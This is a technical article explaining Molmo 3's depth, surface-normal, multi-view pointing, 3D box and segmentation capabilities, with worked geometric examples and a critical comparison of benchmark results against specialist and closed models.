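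Even raw scores can be hard to reproduce. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) tested MoGe-3, the successor to MoGe-2, on the driving dataset KITTI without information about the camera. With the public weights and the official evaluation script, 55.3% of the estimates came within the limit, compared with 85.1% in MoGe-3's own paper. The same procedure reproduced that paper's figures for two other models, so a simple set-up mistake seems unlikely. This 30-point gap is larger than Molmo 3's lead over MoGe-2, which is about 20 points. It would be better to have someone other than Ai2 run both models before relying on that lead.

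There is nonetheless a good reason why a VLM might do better at estimating in metres. Recognising objects helps in judging scale, and *What the Averages Hide* found, according to its subtitle, that specialists fail in everyday scenes "mostly on scale". In UniMetric, Li asked a VLM for the likely height range of familiar objects in a scene and used the answers to set the scale of a specialist's reconstruction.

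If a chair is between 0.8 and 1 metre high and measures 2 units in the reconstruction, one unit is 40 to 50 centimetres. A door that is 1.95 to 2.10 metres high and measures 4.5 units narrows this range to between 43 and 47 centimetres. Across nine geometry models, the method cut the average relative error in depth by 54.2%, with no further training. Molmo 3 learned both what chairs and doors are and how far away they stand in a single network.

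The specialists still have one clear advantage because they estimate the depth of every pixel at once, while Molmo 3 gives it for the points or objects someone asks about. A picture of 1,000 by 750 pixels has 750,000 points, too many to ask about one at a time, so a specialist is still the better choice for a full 3D reconstruction of a room. The specialists are also improving quickly. Two weeks before Molmo 3 came out, Koltun and colleagues (2026) presented a successor to Depth Pro in *Depth Pro 2* that handles both photos and video at full resolution. They report that it beats earlier work on metric accuracy, sharpness and consistency from frame to frame. It is a stronger competitor to Molmo 3 than MoGe-2, which dates from 2025.

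## Judging which way a surface faces, and filtering bad labels

Ai2 trained Molmo 3 to estimate surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, along with depth. A robot that puts a mug on a shelf needs to know whether the shelf is level as well as how far away it is, and an app that hangs a virtual picture on a wall needs to know which way the wall faces. According to Local Model Watch, users can ask for the normal at a marked point or of a named object. Naming the object probably works best for flat things such as floors and doors, since the surface of something like a cat faces different ways at different points.

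### A direction in three numbers

A surface normal is a vector of length one, written n = (x, y, z). The three numbers give its extent along the camera's axes. In one common convention, x runs to the right of the picture, y runs down and z runs away from the camera. If the camera is level, the floor's normal is (0, −1, 0), which points straight up. A wall squarely facing the camera has the normal (0, 0, −1).

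The error of an estimate is the angle θ between the estimated normal n and the true normal n*:

θ = arccos(n · n*)

The dot product n · n* is the sum of the products of the matching components. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a roof rises away from the camera at 37 degrees, so its normal is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and a model estimates (0, −0.6, −0.8). The dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its arccosine gives an angle of 16 degrees between the two normals. The estimated normal corresponds to a steeper roof, with a slope of 53 degrees.

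You can work out a surface's normal from a photo without measuring any depths. In the room corner from the depth examples, the edges of the left wall converge 1,000 pixels to the right of the picture's centre, and the focal length is 866 pixels. The wall therefore runs in the direction (1,000, 0, 866), or (0.76, 0, 0.65) when scaled to length one. Its normal is horizontal, at right angles to this direction, and points to the camera's side of the wall, so it is (0.65, 0, −0.76). A crumpled duvet has no straight edges, but its shading gives some evidence because the folds facing the lamp are brighter.

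The numbers also depend on the camera's orientation. Tilting the camera down by 20 degrees changes the floor's normal to (0, −0.94, −0.34), even though the floor hasn't moved. A model that answered "straight up" would be right about the room but 20 degrees off in the camera's coordinates.

Local Model Watch lists dedicated output heads for pointing and segmentation but none for surface normals, so Molmo 3 presumably writes a normal as numbers in its text answer. This would lose little accuracy, because rounding each component to two decimals shifts the direction by half a degree at most.

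### What a point on Normal-Eval means

Ai2 built eleven new benchmarks for Molmo 3, according to 智东西, including tests of surface direction. The one for normals, Normal-Eval, is scored in points, and higher is better, so the score can't simply be the average error in degrees. It is probably the share of estimates within some angle of the true normal, much as δ1.25 is the share within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Researchers who work on normals often use limits of 11.25, 22.5 and 30 degrees. The estimate for the roof would fail at 11.25 degrees and pass at the other two.

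*PointX* (2026), which presents a system for predicting surface properties from one or more photos, instead reports the mean angular error for normals. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that is 5 degrees off on nine points and exactly backwards on the tenth has a mean error of 22.5 degrees, the same as a model that is 22.5 degrees off on all ten. But with a limit of 11.25 degrees, the first model scores 90% and the second scores 0%.

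### Why normals are hard to label

Training needs many points with known normals, but depth sensors don't measure normals directly. Software usually computes them from the depths of neighbouring points, and small errors in those depths can cause large errors in the normal's angle.

With the 866-pixel focal length, neighbouring pixels show points about 3.5 millimetres apart on a wall that faces the camera from 3 metres away. If the estimated depth of one point is 2 millimetres too large, the wall seems to slope by arctan(2 / 3.46) = 30 degrees. Yet 2 millimetres is less than a thousandth of the distance, and an estimate of 3.7 metres for the same point would count as correct on the depth benchmark.

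Comparing pixels ten apart reduces the angle error to about 3 degrees. But the comparison then spans 3.5 centimetres, which is too coarse for the handle of a mug. It can also cover two surfaces at once. Where a wall meets the floor, the plane that best fits equal parts of both is tilted 45 degrees from each, so the label describes a surface that doesn't exist. A model trained on many such labels will learn to round off corners, because the error is the same every time and so doesn't average out.

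An error in overall scale doesn't affect the normals, though. If every depth is 20% too large, the computed room is 20% larger and all its angles stay the same. An error in the field of view does change the normals, but it matters less than it does for distance. If software treats the 60-degree camera as a 65-degree one, the half-metre object from the depth examples seems almost a tenth closer, but a wall turned 45 degrees from facing the camera seems to be turned 42 degrees. The accuracy of depth labels in metres is therefore not a reliable measure of how good the normals computed from them will be.

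### Checking labels point by point

Ai2 filtered NormPoints, its dataset for surface direction, with the same point-by-point check it used for DepthPoints. 智东西 reports that the check compares the depths around the point, observations from several views, and the results of different estimators. 智东西 doesn't say how closely Ai2 required these to agree, so the numbers in the following examples are only illustrations.

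Checking local depth can catch points where the surface isn't continuous or the sensor is unreliable. Suppose the point lies on the outline of the grey cat, which is 5.7 metres away, and the wall behind it is at 6.5 metres. Ten pixels cover about 7 centimetres at that distance, but the depth jumps by 80 centimetres across them. The computed surface would slope by 85 degrees, as if it were almost edge-on to the camera. The depths near the point fall into two groups that don't fit one plane, so a program can detect the problem and drop the point.

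The software can also compare a surface's normal across two photos, after accounting for how the camera turned between them. If the camera turns 30 degrees to the right, the normal of the wall that faced it changes from (0, 0, −1) to (0.5, 0, −0.87). The two views agree if the second photo gives roughly this direction. A very different direction may mean that one of the depth maps is wrong, or that the object, such as a curtain, moved between the photos.

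PointX offers some support for using several views. On Hypersim and InteriorVerse, two datasets of rendered interiors, its normals became more accurate as it received more images of the same scene. But in an experiment without the system's extra geometric inputs, the model had to infer each camera's orientation from the images alone. This tilted the normals slightly in most sets. In one set of eight images, the model got the orientation of a whole view's normals wrong because that view had little in common with the others. A check between views could likewise reject good labels if it relied on badly estimated camera positions.

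The last comparison is between different methods of estimating the normal. One might compute it from a sensor's depths, for example, while another predicts it from the colours in the photo. Their agreement is strong evidence that a label is right if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose one label in ten is bad, and a second method is wrong equally often, independently of the first. If two wrong answers match by chance one time in ten, then keeping only the labels on which the methods agree accepts 0.1% of all points with bad labels and 81% with good ones. This reduces the share of bad labels from 10% to about 0.1%, but also discards one good label in ten.

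In practice the mistakes will not be fully independent. A mirror, for example, makes a reflected room look like a real room behind the glass from every viewpoint. A reconstruction from photos can place the furniture there, and so can a laser sensor, because its beam bounces off the mirror and returns late. The depths would then be consistent with each other and across views but describe the wrong surface, and only an estimator that recognised the mirror would give a different result.

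As with depth, the check probably rejects more good labels on thin objects than on large flat ones. It tests whether nearby depths fit a plane, which a wall easily passes, while a cable or mug handle covers few pixels and curves within them. This matters for robots, which often have to grip small curved parts. A looser test could keep more of the good labels on those parts, but it would also let in more noise.

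### What the filtering gained

Ai2 tested the filter with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the training recipe. The test used the 4B model after the first training stage, before it had trained on video. According to 智东西, the version trained on filtered labels scored 73.7 on Normal-Eval, 7.1 points higher than a version with low-quality data mixed in. If the score is the percentage of estimates counted as correct, filtering reduced errors by about a fifth.

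This is a large gain for a change that adds no new scenes and doesn't alter the model's design. But the gain depends on how much low-quality data Ai2 mixed in and how bad it was. A small amount of noise would presumably have hurt performance less.

The test may also favour the filtered version. If Ai2 used the same check to select the points in Normal-Eval, the unfiltered version was trained partly on kinds of points that the test leaves out. Some selection is unavoidable when labels may be wrong, but rendered scenes such as those in Hypersim don't need it, because the software that draws them also records which way each surface faces. Comparing the two versions on such scenes, with edges and thin objects included, would show how much of the 7.1-point difference remains.

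### Against other models

Ai2 claims that Molmo 3 outperforms Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at this task. According to 智东西, the claim is based on Normal-Eval, but 智东西 doesn't give the scores.

Faisal does give scores, 66.6 for Molmo 3 8B and 12.3 for GPT-6 Astra, and credits them to "coverage of the release". The Molmo 3 score is doubtful because the weaker version of the 4B model also scored exactly 66.6 in the ablation, and someone could easily have copied it from the wrong chart. The match could also be a coincidence. The second training stage covers many other tasks and may have reduced the model's skill with normals, and the 8B model is no better than the 4B at depth either. Still, it would be surprising for the final 8B model to score 7.1 points below a half-trained smaller model, and the exact match makes a mix-up more likely. The score is best left out of comparisons until someone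 checks it against Ai2's technical report.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 12.3 is strikingly low. Any surface visible in a photo faces at least partly towards the camera, and a program that picked among such directions at random would come within 30 degrees of the true normal up to 13% of the time, within 22.5 degrees up to 8%, and within 11.25 degrees up to 2%. If the score uses the 30-degree limit, the loosest of the common ones, GPT-6 Astra did no better than chance. Such a capable model can probably tell a floor from a wall, so the score may be wrong.

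Different axis conventions could explain part of this gap. In some software, y points up instead of down, so the floor's normal is (0, 1, 0). A model using that convention could identify the floor's direction correctly and still be scored as 180 degrees off. Ai2 presumably stated its convention in the prompt, but a general model may revert to the one more common in its training data, while Molmo 3 was trained on Ai2's. One test would be to reverse each axis in the closed models' answers and score them again. If the scores rose sharply, the gap would be due more to axis conventions than to how well the models judge direction.

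It is unclear how Molmo 3 compares with specialist models at this task, because 智东西 gives their scores for depth and for outlining objects but not for normals. Several specialists that estimate depth, including MoGe-2 and Metric3Dv2, can also predict normals for every pixel at once. Specialists often misjudge scale when estimating depth, but such errors don't affect normals, so MoGe-2 should come closer to Molmo 3 on Normal-Eval than on Depth-Eval and may well beat it.

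## Finding the same point in another view, and placing objects in 3D

Depth and surface direction describe a scene from a single camera position, but many robots have several cameras. A person might mark a mug's handle in the picture from a camera above the table, while the robot uses a camera on its wrist to guide its arm. The software then has to find the same handle in the wrist camera's picture, or report that something hides it.

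*Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into three steps. The model finds the point that an instruction refers to in one view, decides whether that point is visible in the other view, and if it is, gives its position there. In a demonstration, the paper's model used a view of a desk with three toys on it to locate each toy in images from three robots around the desk, so that each robot could fetch the toy nearest to it.

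### Where the point should appear

Take two cameras like the 60-degree one in the depth examples, with a focal length of 866 pixels. Someone marks a point 260 pixels to the right of the first picture's centre and 87 pixels below it. If the point has a depth of 3 metres, its position in space is

(260 × 3 / 866, 87 × 3 / 866, 3) = (0.9, 0.3, 3)

in metres to the right, down and away from the camera. If the other camera stands one metre to the right and faces the same way, the point's position relative to that camera is (−0.1, 0.3, 3). It should therefore appear 866 × 0.1 / 3 = 29 pixels to the left of the centre, and still 87 pixels below it.

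If the mark were on something 6 metres away, that object would appear 115 pixels to the right of the centre in the other picture. Every possible depth gives a position on the same row. If the cameras face in different directions, the row usually becomes a slanted line, called an epipolar line. A program that has the exact camera positions only needs to search along this line. Molmo 3's inputs don't include camera positions, so it has to recognise the place or infer from the pictures how the camera moved.

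The effect of a depth error depends on the angle between the views. If the point is really 3.3 metres away instead of 3, the prediction for the camera one metre to the right is off by only 26 pixels. If that camera is instead 3 metres to the right of the first and 3 metres further into the room, facing left, the prediction is in the middle column of its picture, but the point actually appears 129 pixels to the right. A depth estimate that easily passes Ai2's depth test can therefore put the mark on the wrong object. The model has to correct for this by recognising the object, which is also harder when the two pictures show different sides of it.

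The same geometry can show whether something is hiding the point. In the first example, the point should be 3 metres from the camera on the right. If that camera's depth map gives 1.4 metres at the predicted pixel, a nearer object, such as the back of a chair, is blocking the view. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), which presents a model for robot control, uses a test of this kind. It checks that the point is in front of the camera and inside the picture, then looks up the depth at the nearest pixel.

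Because depth maps contain errors, such a test has to tolerate some difference. With a tolerance of 15 centimetres, it would miss a cereal box standing 10 centimetres in front of the mug. It would also count a logo on the front of the mug as visible from behind, since the mug is less than 15 centimetres thick. But with a tolerance of one centimetre, the test would mark many visible points as hidden because of sensor noise.

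### The MultiViewPoints data

Ai2 made a dataset called MultiViewPoints to teach the model to find the same point in another view. 智东西 reports that its labels went through the same point-by-point check as the labels for depth and surface direction. Depth errors are especially harmful here because they can put the answer at the wrong pixel or mark a visible point as hidden.

Wang and colleagues made this kind of data without having anyone click on matching points. They built their dataset, CrossPoint-378K, from 3D recordings of 900 indoor scenes, taking about one frame in fifty and discarding poor images, which left 23,000. AI models then outlined 58,000 objects and parts that a person might hold or press, such as the handle of a teacup. Software picked a random point in each outline and used the recorded camera positions to calculate where that point appears in other images of the scene.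 The researchers used templates to turn the resulting 111,000 matching pairs into most of the 378,000 questions and answers.

MultiViewPoints presumably also derives its answers from geometry. Its sources are probably more varied, because Ai2 wanted data beyond indoor and traffic scenes. The CrossPoint method also focuses on nameable objects, while a depth check can verify a point anywhere, including on a bare wall.

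### Testing position in the picture and in space

Ai2 built two benchmarks for multi-view pointing. 2D MVP-Eval tests whether a model can locate a point in another picture and determine whether the point is visible there. 3D MVP-Eval tests whether a model can determine the point's position in space.

On 2D MVP-Eval, Molmo 3 8B scores 83.0, GPT-6 Astra 68.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 63.7. Local Model Watch says the score covers both position and visibility, but doesn't explain how Ai2 combines them. The method could matter a lot. If each answer is marked right or wrong and 30 of 100 points are hidden, a model that finds every visible point but never answers "not visible" would score 70, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. So some of Molmo 3's lead could come from recognising when a point is hidden, which it was trained to do, rather than from matching visible points more accurately.

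General models were weak at this a year ago. When Wang and colleagues asked whether a marked point was visible in another view, people were right 92.7% of the time. The best general model, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.5%, and several others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A 3D test depends much more on depth. For a point 3 metres away, a ten-pixel error moves the answer sideways by 3.5 centimetres, while a 10% error in depth moves it by 30 centimetres. A strict error limit in centimetres would therefore mostly test depth once a model has found roughly the right spot. A limit that grows with distance would allow larger errors for far points. 3D questions can also cover hidden points, because a mug behind a chair has no pixel in the picture but still has a position in the room.

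智东西 reports that Molmo 3 8B also came first on 3D MVP-Eval, but doesn't give the scores. Its lead may well be larger there than in 2D, because it estimates depth much better than Gemini 4 Argon. The ranking covers only vision-language models, though, and specialists such as VGGT-Ω, which recover a scene's geometry from pictures, would be tougher competition.

### Why Gemini 4 Argon leads on CrossPoint

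Wang and colleagues' benchmark, CrossPoint-Bench, has 1,000 questions about indoor scenes. In one part, the model must point at the match for a marked point. In another, it only has to choose the match from several candidates. The rest cover visibility and finding things in a single image. A pointing answer counts as correct if it falls anywhere inside the true outline of the target object or part.

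The table gives the scores for that part beside those on 2D MVP-Eval. CroPond-7B is the model that Wang and colleagues trained on CrossPoint-378K, and Molmo-7B-D is a version of the first Molmo.

| Model | 2D MVP-Eval | CrossPoint, pointing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo 3 8B | 83.0 | 90.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.7 | 92.2 |
| CroPond-7B | – | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 16.4 |
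| Molmo-7B-D | – | 3.0 |
| People | – | 93.6 |

Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Molmo 3 on CrossPoint is small enough that it could easily be chance. The percentages that Wang and colleagues report imply that the pointing part has 463 questions, and that Gemini 4 Argon answered 427 correctly and Molmo 3 answered 417. The contrast with Ai2's own test, where Gemini 4 Argon is 19 points behind Molmo 3, does need explaining.

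One likely reason is that the pointing part of CrossPoint contains no hidden targets, so a model that is bad at recognising them isn't penalised. The scoring rule probably matters too, because it suits a strong general model. If the marked point is on a light switch, a model can recognise the switch in the other picture and point at its middle, and the answer counts as correct even if the marked point was near the edge. A point on a bare wall isn't on a distinct object that a model can recognise, so matching it takes more geometric reasoning. If 2D MVP-Eval includes many such points, or requires the answer to be close to the exact spot, it would favour Molmo 3.

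Molmo 3 may also have an advantage on Ai2's benchmark because it trained on data made in a similar way. CrossPoint-Bench and its training data have been public since December 2025, and either company could have trained on them or on the same indoor recordings. CrossPoint-Bench is better evidence that Molmo 3 can do the task outside Ai2's own tests, but it can no longer be used to rank the best models because both models are within four points of the human score.

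A year ago, the task looked very hard for VLMs. The general models that Wang and colleagues tested chose the right candidate about half the time, but pointed to the right place only 12.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.9% on the matching questions in BLINK, an older benchmark that offers candidate points, but only 16.4% on CrossPoint when it had to give the coordinates. Some models reused the first picture's coordinates in the second, but the most common failure was not combining the views into one consistent layout of the scene.

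The version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL that reasons in writing before it answers scored 39.3% on CrossPoint, while the version that answers directly scored 6.5%. This gap fits the idea that recognition helps a lot there, since a model can describe the spot in words, such as "the left armrest of the chair by the window", and then look for it. Molmo 3 uses its pointing head instead of writing coordinates.

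A robot that has to get every step right needs more than 90% accuracy on each one. If finding the target, judging its visibility and matching it each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested chains of steps like this on 90 harder examples, and CroPond-7B completed 55.5% of them.

### From points to boxes

A point in space says where something is but not how much room it takes up. For that, Molmo 3 can draw a 3D box, the block that encloses an object in the scene. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildDet3D*, which presents Ai2's own specialist detector, describe such a box with a centre c, dimensions (w, h, l) in metres, and a rotation R. Each of these takes three numbers at least, so a box has nine. Its eight corners are at

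c + R(±w/2, ±h/2, ±l/2)

and the formula for picture positions shows where to draw them on the photo.

Local Model Watch notes that Molmo 3 produces these boxes from free-form requests, such as "the chair nearest the window". The model has to find the chair from the description, as it does for an ordinary point, and then estimate the chair's distance, size and orientation. It probably writes these numbers as text, as with surface normals.

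Different numbers can describe the same box. A sofa 2 metres long and 0.9 metres deep, turned by 20 degrees, fills the same space as one 0.9 metres long and 2 metres deep, turned by 110 degrees. If the training labels mixed the two descriptions, a model might learn to predict a square box in between, which wouldn't fit the sofa. Huang and colleagues avoid this by converting every label to one standard form.

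Detection tests usually score a box by the volume it shares with the true box, divided by the total volume the two cover. Suppose a model gets the size and rotation of a mug's box right but places it 5 centimetres too far away. If the box is 10 centimetres deep, the two boxes share half their volume, and the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or a third. At 10 centimetres too far, they don't overlap at all, so the score is zero. For a mug one metre away, that is a 10% error in distance, well within the limit on Ai2's depth benchmark. With the same 10% error, a wardrobe 60 centimetres deep and 3 metres away would still score a third. Small objects are therefore much harder to box correctly from a photo.

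### WildDet3D and the limits of a single photo

In April 2026, Ai2 released WildDet3D, a model that predicts 3D boxes around objects. A user can tell it what to find by naming a category, clicking on an object or drawing a 2D box around it. To build the training data, Huang and colleagues had existing models propose 3D boxes for objects that other datasets had already marked in 2D, then asked people to pick the best box or reject them all. The resulting dataset covers more than a million images and 13,500 categories.

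Their main measure is average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false boxes. On their own benchmark, which has more than 700 categories, WildDet3D gets these scores:

| Request | Photo only | Photo and true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Category name | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| 2D box around the object | 24.8 | 47.2 |

An earlier detector, 3D-MOOD, scored 2.3. When WildDet3D has only the photo, drawing a box around the object, which removes the problem of finding it, adds just 2.2 points. Giving the model the true depth adds about 20 points, so judging distance is evidently a much bigger obstacle than locating the object in the picture. Even with both the box and the true depth, the score stays below 50, so errors in size and rotation must matter as well.

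*BOP-Refer* (2026), an outside benchmark for finding objects in 2D and 3D, found that WildDet3D tends to place objects too far away. Without depth input, the typical ratio of predicted to true distance ranged from 1.21 on the best dataset to 4.49 on the worst. WildDet3D probably misjudged how large the objects were, since it had been given the camera's exact properties, including its field of view. With depth from a sensor, the ratio ranged from 1.09 to 1.89. *BOP-Refer* links the remaining error to training, in which only 10% of WildDet3D's examples came with a full depth map and 70% had none.

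Molmo 3 might do better at this, because it is good at estimating distances in metres from a photo and also accepts a depth map. Ai2's new benchmarks include one for 3D detection, but neither 智东西 nor Local Model Watch reports Molmo 3's score on it or a comparison with WildDet3D. Molmo 3's high depth scores are weak evidence that it can place boxes accurately, because a small box leaves little room for error.

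Average precision also tends to favour specialist models. It ranks boxes by confidence, and WildDet3D gives each box a confidence score, so a doubtful box barely lowers its result. A language model that only writes out a list of boxes provides no such ranking. It would be fairer to Molmo 3 to have each model locate one described object at a time and measure how much its box overlaps the correct one.

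For now, WildDet3D is probably the safer choice for finding every chair in a photo. But it takes category names, so Molmo 3 is better suited to a request like "the mug nearest the sink." The two can also work together. Molmo 3 can use the description to point to the mug, and WildDet3D can use that point as its prompt to build the 3D box.

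## Pointing at and outlining what the words name

To measure the distance to "the mug nearest the sink" or draw a 3D box around it, Molmo 3 first has to find that mug in the 2D image. It can mark the mug with a point or outline it with a mask. Molmo 2 could also point, but it wrote each point as text. Molmo 3 uses special tokens instead, an approach Ai2 introduced with its MolmoPoint model in March 2026.

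### Coordinates as text

Most VLMs that can point do so by writing numbers. Molmo 2 writes each point as two three-digit numbers, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, using a separate token for every digit and space. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) count eight tokens per point in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*. At that rate, the model must produce 400 tokens, one after another, to mark fifty sheep.

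Three digits allow 1,000 positions in each direction. In a photo 4,000 pixels wide, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart, which is fine enough for almost any purpose. Getting the digits right is harder, because the image reaches the language model as a long row of vectors, and the model has to learn which numbers belong to which vector for pictures of every shape and size. The usual training on text also suits this task poorly, because it treats digits as symbols. If the right number is 500, the answer 499 has three wrong digits and 600 has only one, although 499 is much closer.

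Ai2 quotes Chris Clark, who leads the research on Molmo, as saying that when the team had trouble training Molmo and Molmo 2, it was often because pointing lagged behind. The team had to tune the mixture of training data more for pointing than for other skills.

### Choosing a piece of the image

MolmoPoint points by picking out one of the image vectors already in its input and then narrowing down the position in two more steps, without writing any numbers. Each step uses one special token, so a point takes three tokens instead of eight.

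The first is a patch token. When the model produces it, a small output part turns the model's internal state at that moment into a query q, a list of 512 numbers. Another turns each image vector i into a key kᵢ of the same length. The score of each image vector is

sᵢ = (kᵢ · q) / √512

and the model selects the one with the highest score. Training raises the score of the correct vector relative to the others. If the request is for the orange cat, the vectors for that part of the picture already contain information about an orange cat, so the model mainly has to learn to produce a query that matches them.

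MolmoPoint shares Molmo 2's design, in which each image vector represents a block of 28 by 28 pixels because the connector has merged four of the encoder's patches. The second token selects one of those four patches, called a subpatch, by comparing a new query with the encoder's vectors from before the merge. The third token selects a cell in a three-by-three grid within that subpatch. Each cell is about 4.7 pixels wide.

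Suppose the target is 300 pixels from the left edge of a crop and 200 from the top. The first token selects the block that spans pixels 280 to 308 across and 196 to 224 down. The second selects the block's top right quarter, and the third selects the middle cell of that quarter's top row. The centre of that cell is at (301, 198), about 2 pixels from the target. If the model makes all three choices correctly, the error is at most 3.3 pixels.

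For large photos, this grid is coarser than text coordinates. With eight crops, a photo 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to less than a third of its width before it reaches the encoder, so a cell covers about 15 pixels of the original. But text coordinates can't recover the fine detail lost in the shrinking. Using more crops makes the cells smaller relative to the picture.

The model's text output contains only these tokens, so a program has to convert them into pixel positions. The sample code on the model's download page, Ai2's *MolmoPoint-8B*, requests the data needed for this conversion when it prepares the image. The code also restricts the model's output so that the three tokens always come in the right order.

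### Finding several objects, and stopping

A model that points at several things needs a way to avoid marking the same one twice. MolmoPoint gives its points in the order their blocks appear in the input, and the software rules out all blocks before the last one chosen. It also rules out a second point in the same subpatch. To help the model keep its place, the scores account for how far each block is from the last one chosen.

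Under these rules, the model can't go back to a sheep it skipped near the start of the order. It also can't give two distant birds more than one point between them if they fall within the same 14-pixel subpatch.

Clark and colleagues also added a "no more points" option that competes with the blocks. Otherwise, once the model had produced a patch token, it would have to choose a block even if nothing in the picture fit. In tests of counting in video, the model gave more than ten points and at least twice as many as it should have in 3.6% of cases with the option and 10.3% without it.

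Removing the fixed order had mixed effects. The score on Point-Bench, a test of pointing in images that Ai2 researchers helped to create, rose from 67.8 to 71.2, possibly because the model could start with the easiest objects. But exact counts in video fell from 36.6% to 24.4%. (The paper's table gives these as the figures for nearly correct counts, but its two labels are evidently swapped, since a model can't be exactly right more often than nearly right.)

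### What the new method gained

The full MolmoPoint model scored 89.2 on PixMo-Points, Ai2's older pointing test, compared with 85.2 for Molmo 2. On Point-Bench, it scored 70.7, compared with 68.7 for Molmo 2 and 89.1 for people. The two models had nearly the same training data, but Clark and colleagues adjusted the mixture and the number of training steps, so the new tokens may not account for the whole gain.

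An experiment with screenshots isolates the effect of the method better. The researchers trained a model that writes coordinates and a model with the new tokens on the same 36,000 artificial screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can locate small items on high-resolution screens, the model that writes coordinates scored 52.3 and the one with the new tokens scored 60.2. When the researchers raised the number of crops to 64, more than in training, the score with the new tokens rose slightly, to 61.1. The scores of models that wrote coordinates fell below 10%, presumably because they had never learned which numbers go with so many patches. The result is relevant to Molmo 3 even though it isn't meant for operating computers, because its users can raise the number of crops to find small things in photos.

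A model also needs fewer examples to learn pointing with the new tokens. With 8,192 training examples, a model that used them scored about 20 points higher than one that wrote coordinates. The full pointing dataset has almost half a million examples. Needing fewer examples probably helped with Molmo 3, where pointing shared the training with many new spatial tasks.

Clark says the team got the idea while looking for a way to point that would work for any input. Coordinates work for images, but they can't mark a passage of text or a moment in an audio clip.

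### What Molmo 3 kept and what it added

Local Model Watch lists two output heads for Molmo 3. The pointing head follows MolmoPoint's approach, though Ai2 may have changed details such as the number of steps or the size of the grid. The "no more points" option would also be a convenient way to answer "not visible" when a point is hidden in another view, though Molmo 3 may simply write that answer as text.

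The segmentation head is the main addition. MolmoPoint produced only points, so when Clark and colleagues needed masks to score its tracking, they passed the points to SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta. That works well if it is clear which object a point belongs to. But a point on a cat's chest could mean the cat, its collar or the patch of white fur, and SAM 2 doesn't receive the words that would identify which one is meant. A model that draws its own masks still has those words available.

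Such heads usually work somewhat like the pointing head. The language model produces a special token for the object, and the head turns the model's internal state at that token into a query. It then scores each position in the image by comparing the query with a vector for that position. Where the pointing head picks the position with the highest score, a mask includes every position whose score is above a threshold. The mask can therefore have any shape, or several separate parts if a chair leg hides the middle of the cat.

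Molmo 3's head probably follows this pattern. It must also work on a finer grid than the encoder's 14-pixel patches, because a mask made of whole patches would have jagged edges. Many earlier systems solved this with a separate decoder already trained to draw masks.

### Scoring points and masks

Tests of pointing have to penalise both missed objects and stray points. Precision is the share of the model's points that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects that it found. F1 combines them:

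F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a picture contains 10 mugs and the model places 9 points, of which 8 are on different mugs. Precision is 8/9 (0.89), recall is 8/10 (0.80), and F1 is 0.84. A model can't get a high F1 by placing far too few points. A single correct point would give perfect precision, but a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of only 0.18.

Masks are scored by intersection over union, or IoU, the same ratio of shared to total size used for 3D boxes but with areas instead of volumes. If the predicted mask has 120 pixels, the true one has 100 and they share 90, the total area is 120 + 100 − 90 = 130 pixels, and the IoU is 90/130 = 0.69. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all the test examples.

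As with boxes, the same error lowers the score more for a small object. A mask that extends 7 pixels beyond a square object on every side scores 0.83 if the object is 140 pixels wide, but only 0.56 if it is 42 pixels wide. Because mIoU is an average, a model that draws every outline a little loosely can get the same mIoU as one that draws perfect outlines but sometimes picks the wrong object.

### The results

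Ai2 tested both skills on PixMoPoints-Eval2, and masks also on SACo/Gold. The first test takes its name from PixMo, Ai2's own data collection. The second comes from Meta, which made it for SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2. These are the scores that Local Model Watch and 智东西 give:

| Model | PixMoPoints-Eval2, points (F1) | PixMoPoints-Eval2, masks (mIoU) | SACo/Gold, masks (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
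| Molmo 3 8B | 86.8 | 68.7 | 84.0 |
| Molmo 3 4B | – | – | 82.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.0 | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4 | – | – |
| SAM 3 | – | – | 92.2 |

Gemini 4 Argon beats Molmo 3 8B on both parts of Ai2's own test, though by only 0.8 points on masks. On depth, Molmo 3 leads it by about 20 points. The closed models have evidently improved a great deal at pointing. On the older PixMo-Points test, GPT-5.2 scored 31.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a rise from 31.6 to 83.4 between two generations of GPT is too large to come only from the change of test.

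For the same reason, Molmo 3's score of 86.8 doesn't show that it points less well than MolmoPoint, which scored 89.2 on the older test. Running MolmoPoint on the new test would show whether pointing got worse when Ai2 added so many other tasks.

Molmo 3 is still the best at pointing among the general open-weight models that Ai2 tested. Its F1 is 86.8, so if its precision and recall are about equal, it misses roughly 13 objects in 100 and a similar share of its points are wrong. That is good enough for a first pass over a photo collection, but someone who needs every object found would need to check the results.

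### Why SAM 3 leads

SAM 3 is a model for drawing masks. According to its download page, Meta's *facebook/sam3*, the user can name a concept, draw a box around an example, or do both, and can also draw boxes around things the model should leave out. Given "cat", it outlines every cat in the picture. It doesn't hold a conversation or answer questions about what the cats are doing.

Its lead over Molmo 3 8B on SACo/Gold is 8.2 points, whereas Molmo 3 beats the specialist MoGe-2 by about 19 points on depth. This is partly because the tasks differ. Recognising familiar things helps a VLM judge depth in metres, but outlining an object doesn't require knowing its real size. The model has to closely follow the cat's edge, which is visible in the picture, and this favours a system built to process fine detail.

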